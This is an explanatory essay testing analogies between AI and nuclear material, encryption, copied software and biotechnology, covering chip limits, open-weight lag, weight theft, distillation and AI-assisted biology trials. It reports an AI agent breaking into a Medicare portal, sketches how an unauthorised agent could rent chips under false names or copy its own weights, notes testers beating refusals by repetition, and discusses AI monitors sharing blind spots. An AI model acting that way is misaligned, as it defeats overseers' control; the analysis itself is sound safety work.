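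AI does have physical bottlenecks. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues reported that even companies with budgets in the billions were waiting months or years for large orders of chips. Memory chips have been in short supply since late 2025, and developers of new data centres often wait years for a connection to the electricity grid. These shortages limit how large a model a company can train and how many customers it can serve. The first groups to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, either had a lot of compute or had received large grants from someone who did.

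But Kapoor and Narayanan's argument applies much more strongly to a bottleneck on a particular capability than to one on the largest models. By the arithmetic above, a supply of chips too small to train a leading model in one year could be enough to match that model a few years later, so a shortage delays catching up but doesn't prevent it. A country building its first bomb faces the uranium bottleneck however long it waits, because the amount of material a bomb needs does not fall by a factor of 27 with time.

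The speed at which rivals catch up is weaker evidence than it seems about whether chip controls would work. Stricter controls might slow rivals if they catch up because they own tens of thousands of chips, but would achieve little if they do so because training has become cheap or because they learn from the leader's published models. All three probably contribute, and the short gap alone cannot show how much each matters.

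Governments have also been less determined to withhold chips than bomb material. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful successor to the H100, to approved customers in China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Refusing to sell chips costs the seller a great deal because they have many ordinary uses, whereas few civilian businesses need plutonium metal. Restrictions also encourage the buyer to make its own chips, although China was already working towards that before 2022. By 2023, Chinese firms had produced an advanced chip for Huawei's phones.

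The nuclear comparison supports using chips to learn who is training the largest models, and perhaps to delay some of them, but it is not a reason to expect chip controls to keep a capability rare for decades, as safeguards have helped to do with nuclear weapons.

### Agents need chips too

However autonomous an AI agent is, it runs only while chips are performing its calculations, and the owner of those chips can switch them off. More agents working for longer need more chips, so compute limits the total work agents can do, just as it limits training. It also limits how much people can monitor agents. OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity on about 7,000 chips, which would draw about 9 megawatts if they were H100s.

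But counting the input does less to prevent harm from AI agents than from nuclear material. An inspector who finds plutonium under seal at its declared location has learned that it is safe for now. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal, it was running on the company's own systems, so an inspector who counted OpenAI's chips that day would have found none missing. The harm came from what the chips were computing, which only someone with access to the agent's activity could have seen.

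An agent running without its developer's permission would be harder still to find by looking for large data centres. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that one copy of a trained model needs perhaps only a few dozen chips. Thirty-six H100s would draw less than 50 kilowatts, too little for a satellite to pick out. The agent, or a person helping it, could rent the chips under a false name or break into other people's computers. Cloud companies are better placed than treaty inspectors to notice this, since they can check who their customers are, spot unexplained use and cut off intruders they detect. They can't do this when someone runs the model on privately owned hardware.

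## What can be inferred from the near-zero cost of copying software?

A trained AI model is a file. It costs a great deal to make but, like a song, a web page or a browser, almost nothing to copy. People infer from this that a few companies will dominate the market, that nobody can take back a released model, that models will leak despite restrictions on sharing, and that AI will become nearly free to use. The evidence for these conclusions is uneven, mainly because running a model costs far more than copying it.

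### Few producers, many users

Economists call such products information goods. If the first copy costs F to produce and each unit sold costs c to supply, a firm that sells q units has an average cost of

F/q + c.

For music or a browser, c is close to zero. Companies that sell access to an AI model usually charge by the token, a short fragment of text that the model reads or writes, and c is the cost of the computing needed to process it. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model, and supplying a million tokens costs 50 cents. If it sells a quadrillion tokens, its average cost is $1.50 per million. A rival that spent as much on an equally good model but sells a tenth as many tokens has an average cost of $10.50 per million. The larger firm can charge $3 per million, make a profit and still put its rival out of business. Markets like this tend to have few producers and many users.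 Makrehchi finds this pattern in personal computers, the internet and mobile phones, and expects it to continue with AI.

A firm that downloads an open-weight model can sell access to it without paying F. Competition then pushes the price towards c, and the developer can't recover what it spent. Mistral, a French AI company, uses a licence to avoid this. News.at's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that customers may retrain the company's largest model and use it commercially, but a firm that wants to offer it to others as a service needs a separate licence. This restriction works only against firms that Mistral can find and sue. Concentration among AI producers therefore depends on the leading developers keeping their weights private and staying well ahead of the models that others give away.

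### Trying to keep encryption at home

The United States spent about two decades trying to stop encryption, a kind of information good, from spreading abroad. According to Vermeer, only the government had much use for encryption until the 1970s. Then academics with grants from the National Science Foundation invented public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages, and businesses began to need encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that its targets would start using strong encryption. It asked the foundation to stop funding the research, without success. It then told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that a symposium on cryptography would violate arms-export rules, which led to congressional hearings and press reports of harassment. In 1979 the agency tried talking to universities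 instead, and they agreed on a limited review of research.

The government also classed encryption products as munitions. Companies could export strong encryption only if the product included key escrow, which keeps a spare key for authorised requests. In the 1990s, exported software was usually limited to 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and a computer that tests a billion a second can try them all in 18 minutes. The same computer would need about 10²² years to try every 128-bit key, the strength that American customers could buy.

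Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export controls. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon turned up abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. PGP's code also came out in printed books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the software. In 1996 a National Academies report concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. New legislation and free-speech lawsuits then weakened the controls, and within a few years the government had dismantled most of them.

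Vermeer's verdict is more mixed than this story suggests. The controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, perhaps because most people use whatever encryption their software comes with. But motivated users still got it, and they may have been the ones the security agencies worried about most. The controls also hurt people who obeyed them, because engineers built weak "export-grade" options into technical standards, and these remained a danger long after the rules had gone. Vermeer links the practice to flaws that researchers found in 2023 in TETRA, a radio standard for emergency services.

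A single copy of PGP outside the United States was enough to supply everybody else, and the same is true of a model's weights. But encryption also spread despite export controls because the mathematics was public, so a competent programmer abroad could write an equivalent program on an ordinary computer. Building the equivalent of a leading AI model takes thousands of chips as well as knowledge. A government that restricted the export of weights would therefore have fewer sources of leaks to guard against than the NSA did, though any one of them could undo the policy.

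### A trillion parameters in two hours

Large size does little to prevent people from copying a released model. Mistral (2026) lists Mistral Large 4 as having 1.05 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, they take up 1.05 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Transferring them takes about 2.3 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or about a day on a home connection a tenth as fast. Anyone has been able to download the weights since 29 October 2026.

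Anyone who copied Mistral's weights can keep them, whatever the company later decides. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (2026) that a developer with private weights can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up these options. Users benefit because they can build on a model that its maker can't change or discontinue, and can run it without sending their data to anyone.

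Developers can also train a model to decline harmful requests, but AISI notes that people who have the weights can often remove this training easily. Mistral says that Mistral Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, the highest measured rate among open models, but this figure comes from its own tests of the model as published. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, declined some of AISI's test tasks, the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

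### What it takes to run the file

A browser runs on the computer that downloaded it, but a model's weights have to fit in the memory of specialised chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Mistral Large 4 would need at least 14 of them at one byte per parameter. Newer chips hold more, and Mistral also offers a compressed version. News.at reports that every example in the model's documentation uses eight chips, as did the launch command that Mistral published for the model's 675-billion-parameter predecessor.

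Mistral has cut the model's calculation much more than its memory use. The model contains 128 specialised parts, called experts, and each step uses only four of them plus one that all steps share. About 52 billion parameters, or 5%, are therefore active at a time. But all the experts have to stay loaded, because the next step may need different ones.

An eight-chip server costs much less per token when many people share it. Suppose each chip rents for $3 an hour, so the server costs $24 an hour. A single user who receives 50 tokens a second gets 180,000 tokens an hour, which works out to $133 per million. If thousands of people share the server and it produces 10,000 tokens a second in total, the cost falls to 67 cents per million. Mistral itself charges $2.10 per million tokens that the model writes and $0.70 per million that it reads.

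People who download a free model can thus end up paying much more than customers of a busy service. Running the model on their own hardware gives them privacy, while the cheaper service sends their requests through a company that could notice misuse. PGP's users never faced this choice, because their own computers could encrypt a message in moments. Running a capable model privately does get easier over time. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of leading models from a year or less earlier.

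### Cheaper tokens, bigger jobs

Makrehchi writes that trained models push the marginal cost of tasks such as translating and summarising towards zero. For short tasks this is about right. At Mistral's price, writing a 1,000-token summary costs a fifth of a cent. Prices have also fallen quickly. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 at $30 per million tokens read and $60 per million written, roughly 43 and 29 times what Mistral charges for a much stronger model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes DeepSeek-R1 as rivalling OpenAI's o1 in early 2025 at a thirtieth of the cost.

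People disagree about whether the cost of a completed task has fallen too. If a token costs P, an attempt uses N tokens, and attempts succeed with probability s, the expected cost of one success is

PN/s,

as long as failures use as many tokens as successes. Suppose an agent uses 200,000 tokens per attempt at $10 per million and succeeds 40% of the time. Each success costs $5. A later agent pays only $1 per million, but it works on the problem for 4 million tokens and succeeds 80% of the time. Each success still costs $5, although the price of a token has dropped by 90%.

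People who say that costs are falling usually compare costs for the same task, and AISI's figures support them. On cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released four months later, cost $6.12. The gap was much wider between Claude Opus 4.5, at $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices, so what users pay may differ.

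Sceptics point out that people often use better models to attempt longer jobs. One of AISI's longer tests is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. It allowed each model 100 million tokens per run. A run cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But GLM-5.2 typically stalled after about step 11, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a second-tier Claude model from seven months earlier. A low price per token doesn't make a job cheap if the model can't finish it.

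Both sides can be right, since any particular task can get cheaper while the most ambitious task people attempt gets more expensive. The comparison with music and browsers therefore works fairly well for routine uses such as translation but poorly for long-running agents, which can cost more to run even as tokens get cheaper.

### How long until rivals publish an equivalent

The cost of copying determines how fast a model spreads once somebody publishes its weights, but not how soon an open-weight model reaches a given capability. Researchers estimate that delay by comparing the best open-weight models with earlier closed ones. Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was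 not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

The estimated lag between open-weight and closed models depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the test data. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the average lag to six months. The definition matters for models such as Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 151.6 in April 2026. That is above the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August but below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached in November. The margins of error of all three overlap.

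AISI ran its own tests of cyber ability, using 70 short tasks and longer simulated attacks. The short tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that normally require a specialist with ten years' experience.

| Source | What it measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
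| AISI, summer 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months |

The lag shows no clear trend. AISI's figure has shrunk from the 6–10 months it measured through most of 2025, while Epoch AI's general figure has risen from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. These estimates cover different skills and periods, and AISI treats its result on the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Epoch AI also thinks its general figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them to the public tests, and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

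A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability if the leading models have just improved sharply. AISI recorded some of its biggest jumps in April 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce those jumps. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Later that year, the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot. The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw).

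The lag also depends on companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot and Mistral paying to build strong models and then choosing to publish them. If they stopped publishing, the lag would grow, even though copying would be as cheap as ever. If they continue, AISI expects defenders to have only a short time to prepare before today's leading cyber abilities become available without safeguards.

Firefox's developers publish repairs in the browser's open code before the update reaches users, and anyone who studies a repair can work out the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that, in its tests, GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. Cheap copying also helps defenders, because one repair can protect every copy of a browser, but each computer is protected only once it has installed the repair.

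### Theft and distillation

Companies that keep their weights private still have to guard them. Stolen plutonium leaves a shortfall in a plant's inventory, but copying a model leaves the original untouched, so the owner has to monitor outgoing data to detect a theft. The size of the file helps, because a terabyte leaving a data centre in two hours is conspicuous. If a company capped unexplained outgoing traffic at 1 megabit per second, the transfer would take 97 days. Such a cap could not have contained PGP, which fitted on a floppy disk. It also wouldn't stop an employee with a hard drive, and a thief could compress the weights to shorten the transfer.

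A rival can also copy some of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, developers put many questions to a strong model and train their own model to give similar answers. Ten billion tokens of answers at $10 per million would cost $100,000, a tiny fraction of what a leading model costs to develop. The model's owner can ban accounts that ask suspiciously many questions, but it can't prevent distillation entirely, because it has to give customers the answers they pay for. Record companies have a similar problem, since a customer who can play a song can also record it.

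Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation contributes to the short lag, since rivals also have their own chips and researchers. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at exploits, possibly because safeguards on the American models block answers about exploits and so keep rivals from collecting them as training data. If so, a distilled model learns only what the original shows its customers, and it lacks some abilities that an identical stolen copy would have. The expectation that controls at the source will leak therefore holds most strongly for stolen or published weights and less strongly for a closed model that rivals can only query.

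### Copies that do the work

When someone copies a word processor, one more person can write with it, but that person still has to do the writing. An AI agent can do some of the work itself, so each new copy also adds a worker. The number of people with time to use a program limits how much an extra copy is worth. That limit is much looser for agents, because one person can set many of them to work.

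If the eight-chip server produces 10,000 tokens a second, it can supply 200 agents with 50 tokens a second each, at 12 cents an hour per agent. Real agents cost more, partly because they keep rereading the record of what they have done. They also make mistakes that somebody has to find. Still, a firm could add 200 agents with only more chips, whereas 200 new accountants would each need years of training. When a developer teaches a model a new skill, every later copy has it from the start.

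Because copying software costs almost nothing, a leak of an AI agent's weights is more serious than a leak of ordinary software. Someone who steals the weights can run as many copies as their chips allow, and each copy can do work that a stolen word processor would still need a person to do. Anyone who downloads a published model can do the same, and its developer can't recall the copies. All the copies share the same flaws. An agent that could copy its own weights wouldn't need a person to decide on each new copy, but every copy would still need someone's chips to run on.

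## What does biotechnology's record tell us about dual-use AI?

Like AI models, the results of biological research cost almost nothing to copy. For decades anyone with access to a good library has been able to read how viruses infect cells and how scientists alter them. Yet deliberate attacks with living agents have killed very few people since the Second World War. Because biotechnology and AI are both dual-use, this record encourages hope that society can also live with powerful AI.

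The term "dual-use" blends two facts: the same knowledge can serve good and bad ends, and turning knowledge into harm takes skill, materials and time. Research that helps doctors prevent a disease may also help somebody spread it. AI clearly has the same double purpose, since a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair them or exploit them, and this is the reason to worry. Biotechnology's good record comes mostly from the difficulty of causing harm, so it supports a similar hope for AI only if AI leaves that difficulty in place.

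### Why reading the papers was not enough

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for skill that people learn by practice and can't fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how laboratories learned to build a new type of laser. He found no team that had succeeded using written sources alone. Every successful team had been in contact with people who had already built one.

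In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found a similar pattern in state biological weapons programmes. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, but when it moved production of one weapon to a new plant, written instructions were not enough. The plant needed several years and experienced staff from elsewhere. She also blames the way governments ran such programmes, because secrecy kept teams apart and made it hard for them to learn from one another's mistakes.

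Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had plenty of money and members with scientific degrees, but its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s killed nobody, as far as investigators could tell. It did more harm with a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, which killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 also suggest that biological attacks depend on specialist skill. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who already had that skill, although a National Academies panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove he was responsible.

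The need for skill doesn't fully explain the record of biological weapons, because few people have wanted to spread disease. Governments may also have hidden successes. But a lack of motive doesn't explain why Aum Shinrikyo failed, or why a superpower with full written instructions also had to send people.

### Why the Asilomar rules held

Biologists also controlled their own work, and people who want AI researchers to do the same often cite them as an example. In the early 1970s scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause cancer. A committee asked researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments. Vermeer reports that all academic and industrial laboratories observed the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar and agreed to resume the work under restrictions,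 which soon became US guidelines.

One reason the rules held is that few laboratories could do the experiments, so one meeting could bring together many of the people whose cooperation mattered. The most capable AI models also come from a handful of companies. But open-weight developers have been matching the leaders' general abilities within months, so an agreement among the leaders would only briefly keep a new ability from spreading.

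The rules had force because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, could withdraw grants from anyone who broke them. Martin Cline, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal funding because he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval. The rules did not bind private companies, though most followed them. The leading AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, so no public funder has comparable leverage over them. The US Defense Department comes closest, with $800 million in contracts with four of them, but a customer that wants the product is in a weak position to threaten to stop its development.

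The biologists also shared a professional norm. Those who proposed the moratorium were giving up their own experiments, and a colleague who ignored it would have lost standing. AI researchers share no such norm. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, because it feared misuse. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but no leading company did so.

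Scientists also gave up fairly little by obeying the rules. The moratorium lasted less than a year, and the NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978 as the feared hazards did not appear. Nobody knows whether scientists would have kept complying if the danger had proved real and the restrictions had stayed tight for decades.

Asilomar was also about accidents, and the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. Five Soviet scientists attended and joined the consensus while their government was secretly expanding the weapons programme that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes. That programme breached a treaty that came into force a month after the meeting. The history is therefore evidence that open scientific communities can agree to work carefully, but we can learn little from it about people who intend harm.

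By the 2010s these conditions had weakened in biology itself. CRISPR, a precise and fairly cheap gene-editing tool, gave many laboratories the ability to alter human embryos. Scientists quickly called for a moratorium on using it to create babies, but in 2018 a Chinese researcher announced that he had done so, violating his country's regulations. Vermeer notes that other researchers had known and not stopped him. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. After his announcement, some scientists called for a global moratorium, but other leading scientists opposed it.

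### Whom does publication help?

Even if the rules can't reach people who intend harm, scientists can still decide what to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that the effect of publishing a result on security depends on whether attackers or defenders can make better use of it. Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders, because the software's maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically, and attackers might well have found the flaw anyway.

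Other fields lack such easy remedies. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace each building's lock system. Some viruses, such as HIV, have no vaccine. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped countries build bombs without helping them survive a nuclear attack.

Attackers also differ in how much they gain. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Their idea can be put as a simple formula. If a is the chance that someone could apply a published result, and d is the chance that they would have obtained it anyway, then publication raises their chance of being able to use it by about

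a(1 − d).

Suppose, for illustration, that a novice has a 2% chance of being able to use a published method (a = 0.02) and no chance of obtaining it without publication (d = 0). A trained technician has a = 0.6 and d = 0.1, and a state laboratory has a = 0.95 and d = 0.9. Publication then raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points for the novice, 54 for the technician and 9.5 for the state laboratory. An AI model that explains a paper and answers questions about it raises a, mostly for people who start with a low value. If it raised the novice's a to 0.3, publication would add 30 points for the novice, 15 times as much as before, and there are far more novices than technicians.

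Researchers often defend publishing by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. The scientists who observed the 1974 moratorium in effect made their decision that way.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI often exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices. Detection tools are of limited use because attackers can run them on their own fakes and discard the ones that would be caught.

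The argument is conceptual and dates from before AI models were very useful to hackers or biologists. Its logic still applies if we consider each use of AI separately. If an AI tool finds software flaws, defenders can patch them, but if it helps design viruses, they still face a slow search for vaccines. A single publication policy for all AI models would therefore be too strict for some uses or too lax for others.

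### When both sides invest more

AI can multiply the effort of attackers and defenders at the same time. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask who benefits when both sides increase their investment. In their model of cyberattacks, a system has N hidden flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D, each at random, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. When neither has found every flaw, the attacker can expect to be left with

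S = A(1 − D/N)

usable flaws. If N is 10 and each side finds two, the attacker keeps 1.6 on average. If each finds five, the attacker keeps 2.5. But the number falls back to 1.6 when each finds eight, and to zero when each finds all ten. Equal growth in effort thus helps the attacker until both sides find half the flaws, and then helps the defender.

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this pattern follows whenever four conditions hold:

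- A fully defended point stops an attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point.
- At lower levels of investment, the attacker can find gaps.
- The whole attack fails if it fails at every point, and does some damage if it succeeds at any.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. In that case, more spending by both sides keeps favouring the attacker.

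They leave attacks with pathogens to future work, so their result gives no reason to expect biological defence to win eventually. The first two conditions look doubtful for pathogens. A vaccine against one disease usually does nothing against another, and some diseases have no vaccine. Cleaner indoor air and good masks work against many airborne diseases at once and could make full coverage more realistic, but nobody has shown that they would be enough. Even for software, the model's assumption that no new flaws appear is optimistic. However, the model also assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, which favours the defender.

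### 153 novices in a laboratory

Researchers can test whether AI gives people the skill that used to be scarce. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence of steps. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group they came from.

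| Share completing the core sequence | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

Chance could easily explain the difference between the groups. But so few people finished that the trial could also easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, they therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect or even reduced success, and a threefold improvement is unlikely. The group with AI also got further on average, and for 21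 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it.

The details cast some doubt on the idea that tacit skill is the main barrier. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard for novices, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the internet group and 69% of the AI group managed it. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because watching someone's hands conveys what text can't. Participants struggled more with a design task that depended more on information than dexterity, and the models often gave wrong answers on it. Models released since then may be better at that task.

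Real conditions would be harder in some ways, because the trial supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks. They could be easier in other ways, because participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and many used the models clumsily. For example, two in five of those with AI never showed it a photograph of their work.

### Stronger models and better-trained users

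By June 2026 the companies were testing much more capable models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two versions of the same underlying model. The public can use Fable 5, which has filters for dangerous biology, while only vetted partners can use Mythos 5, which lacks the relevant safeguards. Anthropic writes that this second version "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

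Anthropic sorts the danger into two levels. At the lower level, a model can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached this level, though it says it can't be sure. At the higher level, a model can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached this level, but found this much harder to judge than for earlier models.

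Its strongest evidence came from an exercise with a beneficial goal, protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Six biologists with doctorates each spent 16 hours working with an expert in using AI models. Three specialised in plant disease, including two world-leading experts, and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams produced better plans than any specialist team. The judges estimated that similar plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

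This suggests that the model made up for missing specialist knowledge, but there were only six teams. If specialist training made no difference, generalists would do at least this well by chance one time in five, so the result can't rule out a modest advantage for specialists. Every team had AI, so the judges could only estimate the time it saved. Nobody carried out the plans the teams wrote.

Anthropic also reports that the model helped people more if they already knew more. In Anthropic's chemical weapons tests, the model performed at the level of the user's expertise. It made arithmetic errors and presented invented figures as confidently as ones it had looked up, so only users who could check its work could tell them apart. This fits the trial with novices, who often lacked the knowledge to notice a wrong answer.

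The two findings are therefore compatible. Hong and colleagues tested beginners in the laboratory with models from 2025, while Anthropic mostly tested trained people on paper with a model from 2026. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of novices using models as strong as Mythos 5. Anthropic also judged its own product with tests it chose. In an outside review of Anthropic's assessment of the later Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes that the newest automated test it knows of for the higher danger level dates from 28 May 2026, before Mythos 5 came out.

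### If an AI supplies the missing skill

An AI that supplied the missing skill would remove part of the difficulty that has protected people from biological weapons. AI can already supply explicit knowledge and some of the judgement that used to come from colleagues. It can't yet do the physical work or provide materials or a working laboratory. As with software releases, speeding up one step helps only until another step becomes the limit, and physical work and supplies will probably limit attackers for longer than knowledge does. Sellers of synthetic DNA, for instance, can check what customers order. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for AI connected to tools that automate laboratory work. An agent that ran a robotic laboratory could do some of the physical work.

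The need for skill also protected people because learning laboratory biology used to mean spending years among other biologists, who passed on their norms and might notice a student with alarming plans. In 1975, the Asilomar consensus could reach most of the people able to do the dangerous experiments. Someone who learns from an AI model at home acquires the ability without spending those years in the profession.

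Attackers in computer security need few materials and grow no cultures, so the skill needed to exploit a published flaw provided most of the protection against attacks. An AI that supplies that skill removes nearly all of this protection, although defenders can still send out a patch. In biology, more of the protection would remain because attackers also need materials and must grow cultures, but defenders would be slower to respond if it failed.

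AI companies that keep their weights private can replace some of the lost protection by filtering requests. When the filters on Anthropic's Fable 5 detect a worrying question about biology, they block it or pass it to a less capable model. But Anthropic thinks a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of getting at the unfiltered model, for example by stealing its weights.

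## Do the regularities of safety engineering hold for AI?

Filters on dangerous questions sometimes fail, so AI companies add other safeguards behind them. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment*, "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy." Nuclear engineers have long worked this way. In a typical reactor, metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel holds the tubes, a concrete building surrounds the vessel, and several separate systems can supply cooling water.

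Engineers in nuclear power and aviation rely on three regularities to judge how safe a design is: independent safeguards rarely fail together, a long run of successful tests shows that failures are rare, and careful analysis can list the ways a system might fail. Each depends on facts about those machines that may not be true of AI models.

### When safeguards fail together

Suppose a safeguard fails 1% of the times people need it. If a second safeguard is equally reliable and fails independently, both fail 1% of 1% of the time, or once in 10,000 times.

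Accidents have taught engineers to distrust this multiplication. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the foam seal around some cables. Cables for supposedly separate safety systems ran close together, and the fire knocked out the emergency cooling for one reactor, although operators cooled it by other means. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst in flight. Fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, which left the pilots without normal controls, and 112 of the 296 people aboard died.

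These are common-cause failures, in which safeguards fail together because they share a weakness. A simple way to allow for them is to estimate the share b of each safeguard's failures that come from a cause that disables all the safeguards at once. If each fails with probability p, the chance that two fail together is about

(1 − b)²p² + bp.

The first term covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and the second covers failures from the shared cause. For p = 1%, the formula and its extension to three safeguards give the following chances that every safeguard fails.

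| Number of safeguards | b = 0 | b = 0.1 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 | 1 in 100 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 | 1 in 100 |

Even if only 10% of failures come from causes that safeguards share, a second safeguard loses most of its benefit and a third loses nearly all of it. Nuclear engineers therefore try to make safeguards differ. They may drive one pump with steam and another with an electric motor, and put them in separate rooms.

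Software is harder to diversify. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities independently write 27 versions of the same program, then ran each version on a million test cases. More than one version failed on 1,255 of those cases, far more than expected if the failures were independent. People who work separately on the same problem can still make mistakes on the same hard parts.

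Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) lists three OpenAI safeguards: training models to behave as intended, monitoring what they do, and limiting what they can reach. A network that cuts a cluster of computers off from the internet doesn't depend on any model's judgement, so it has little in common with the other two. Monitoring relies heavily on AI. Classifiers examine a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI also expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If a monitor is trained on the same data with the same methods as the model it watches, both may overlook the same things. In the extreme case of two copies with the same blind spot, b is 1, and the second copy adds no protection there.

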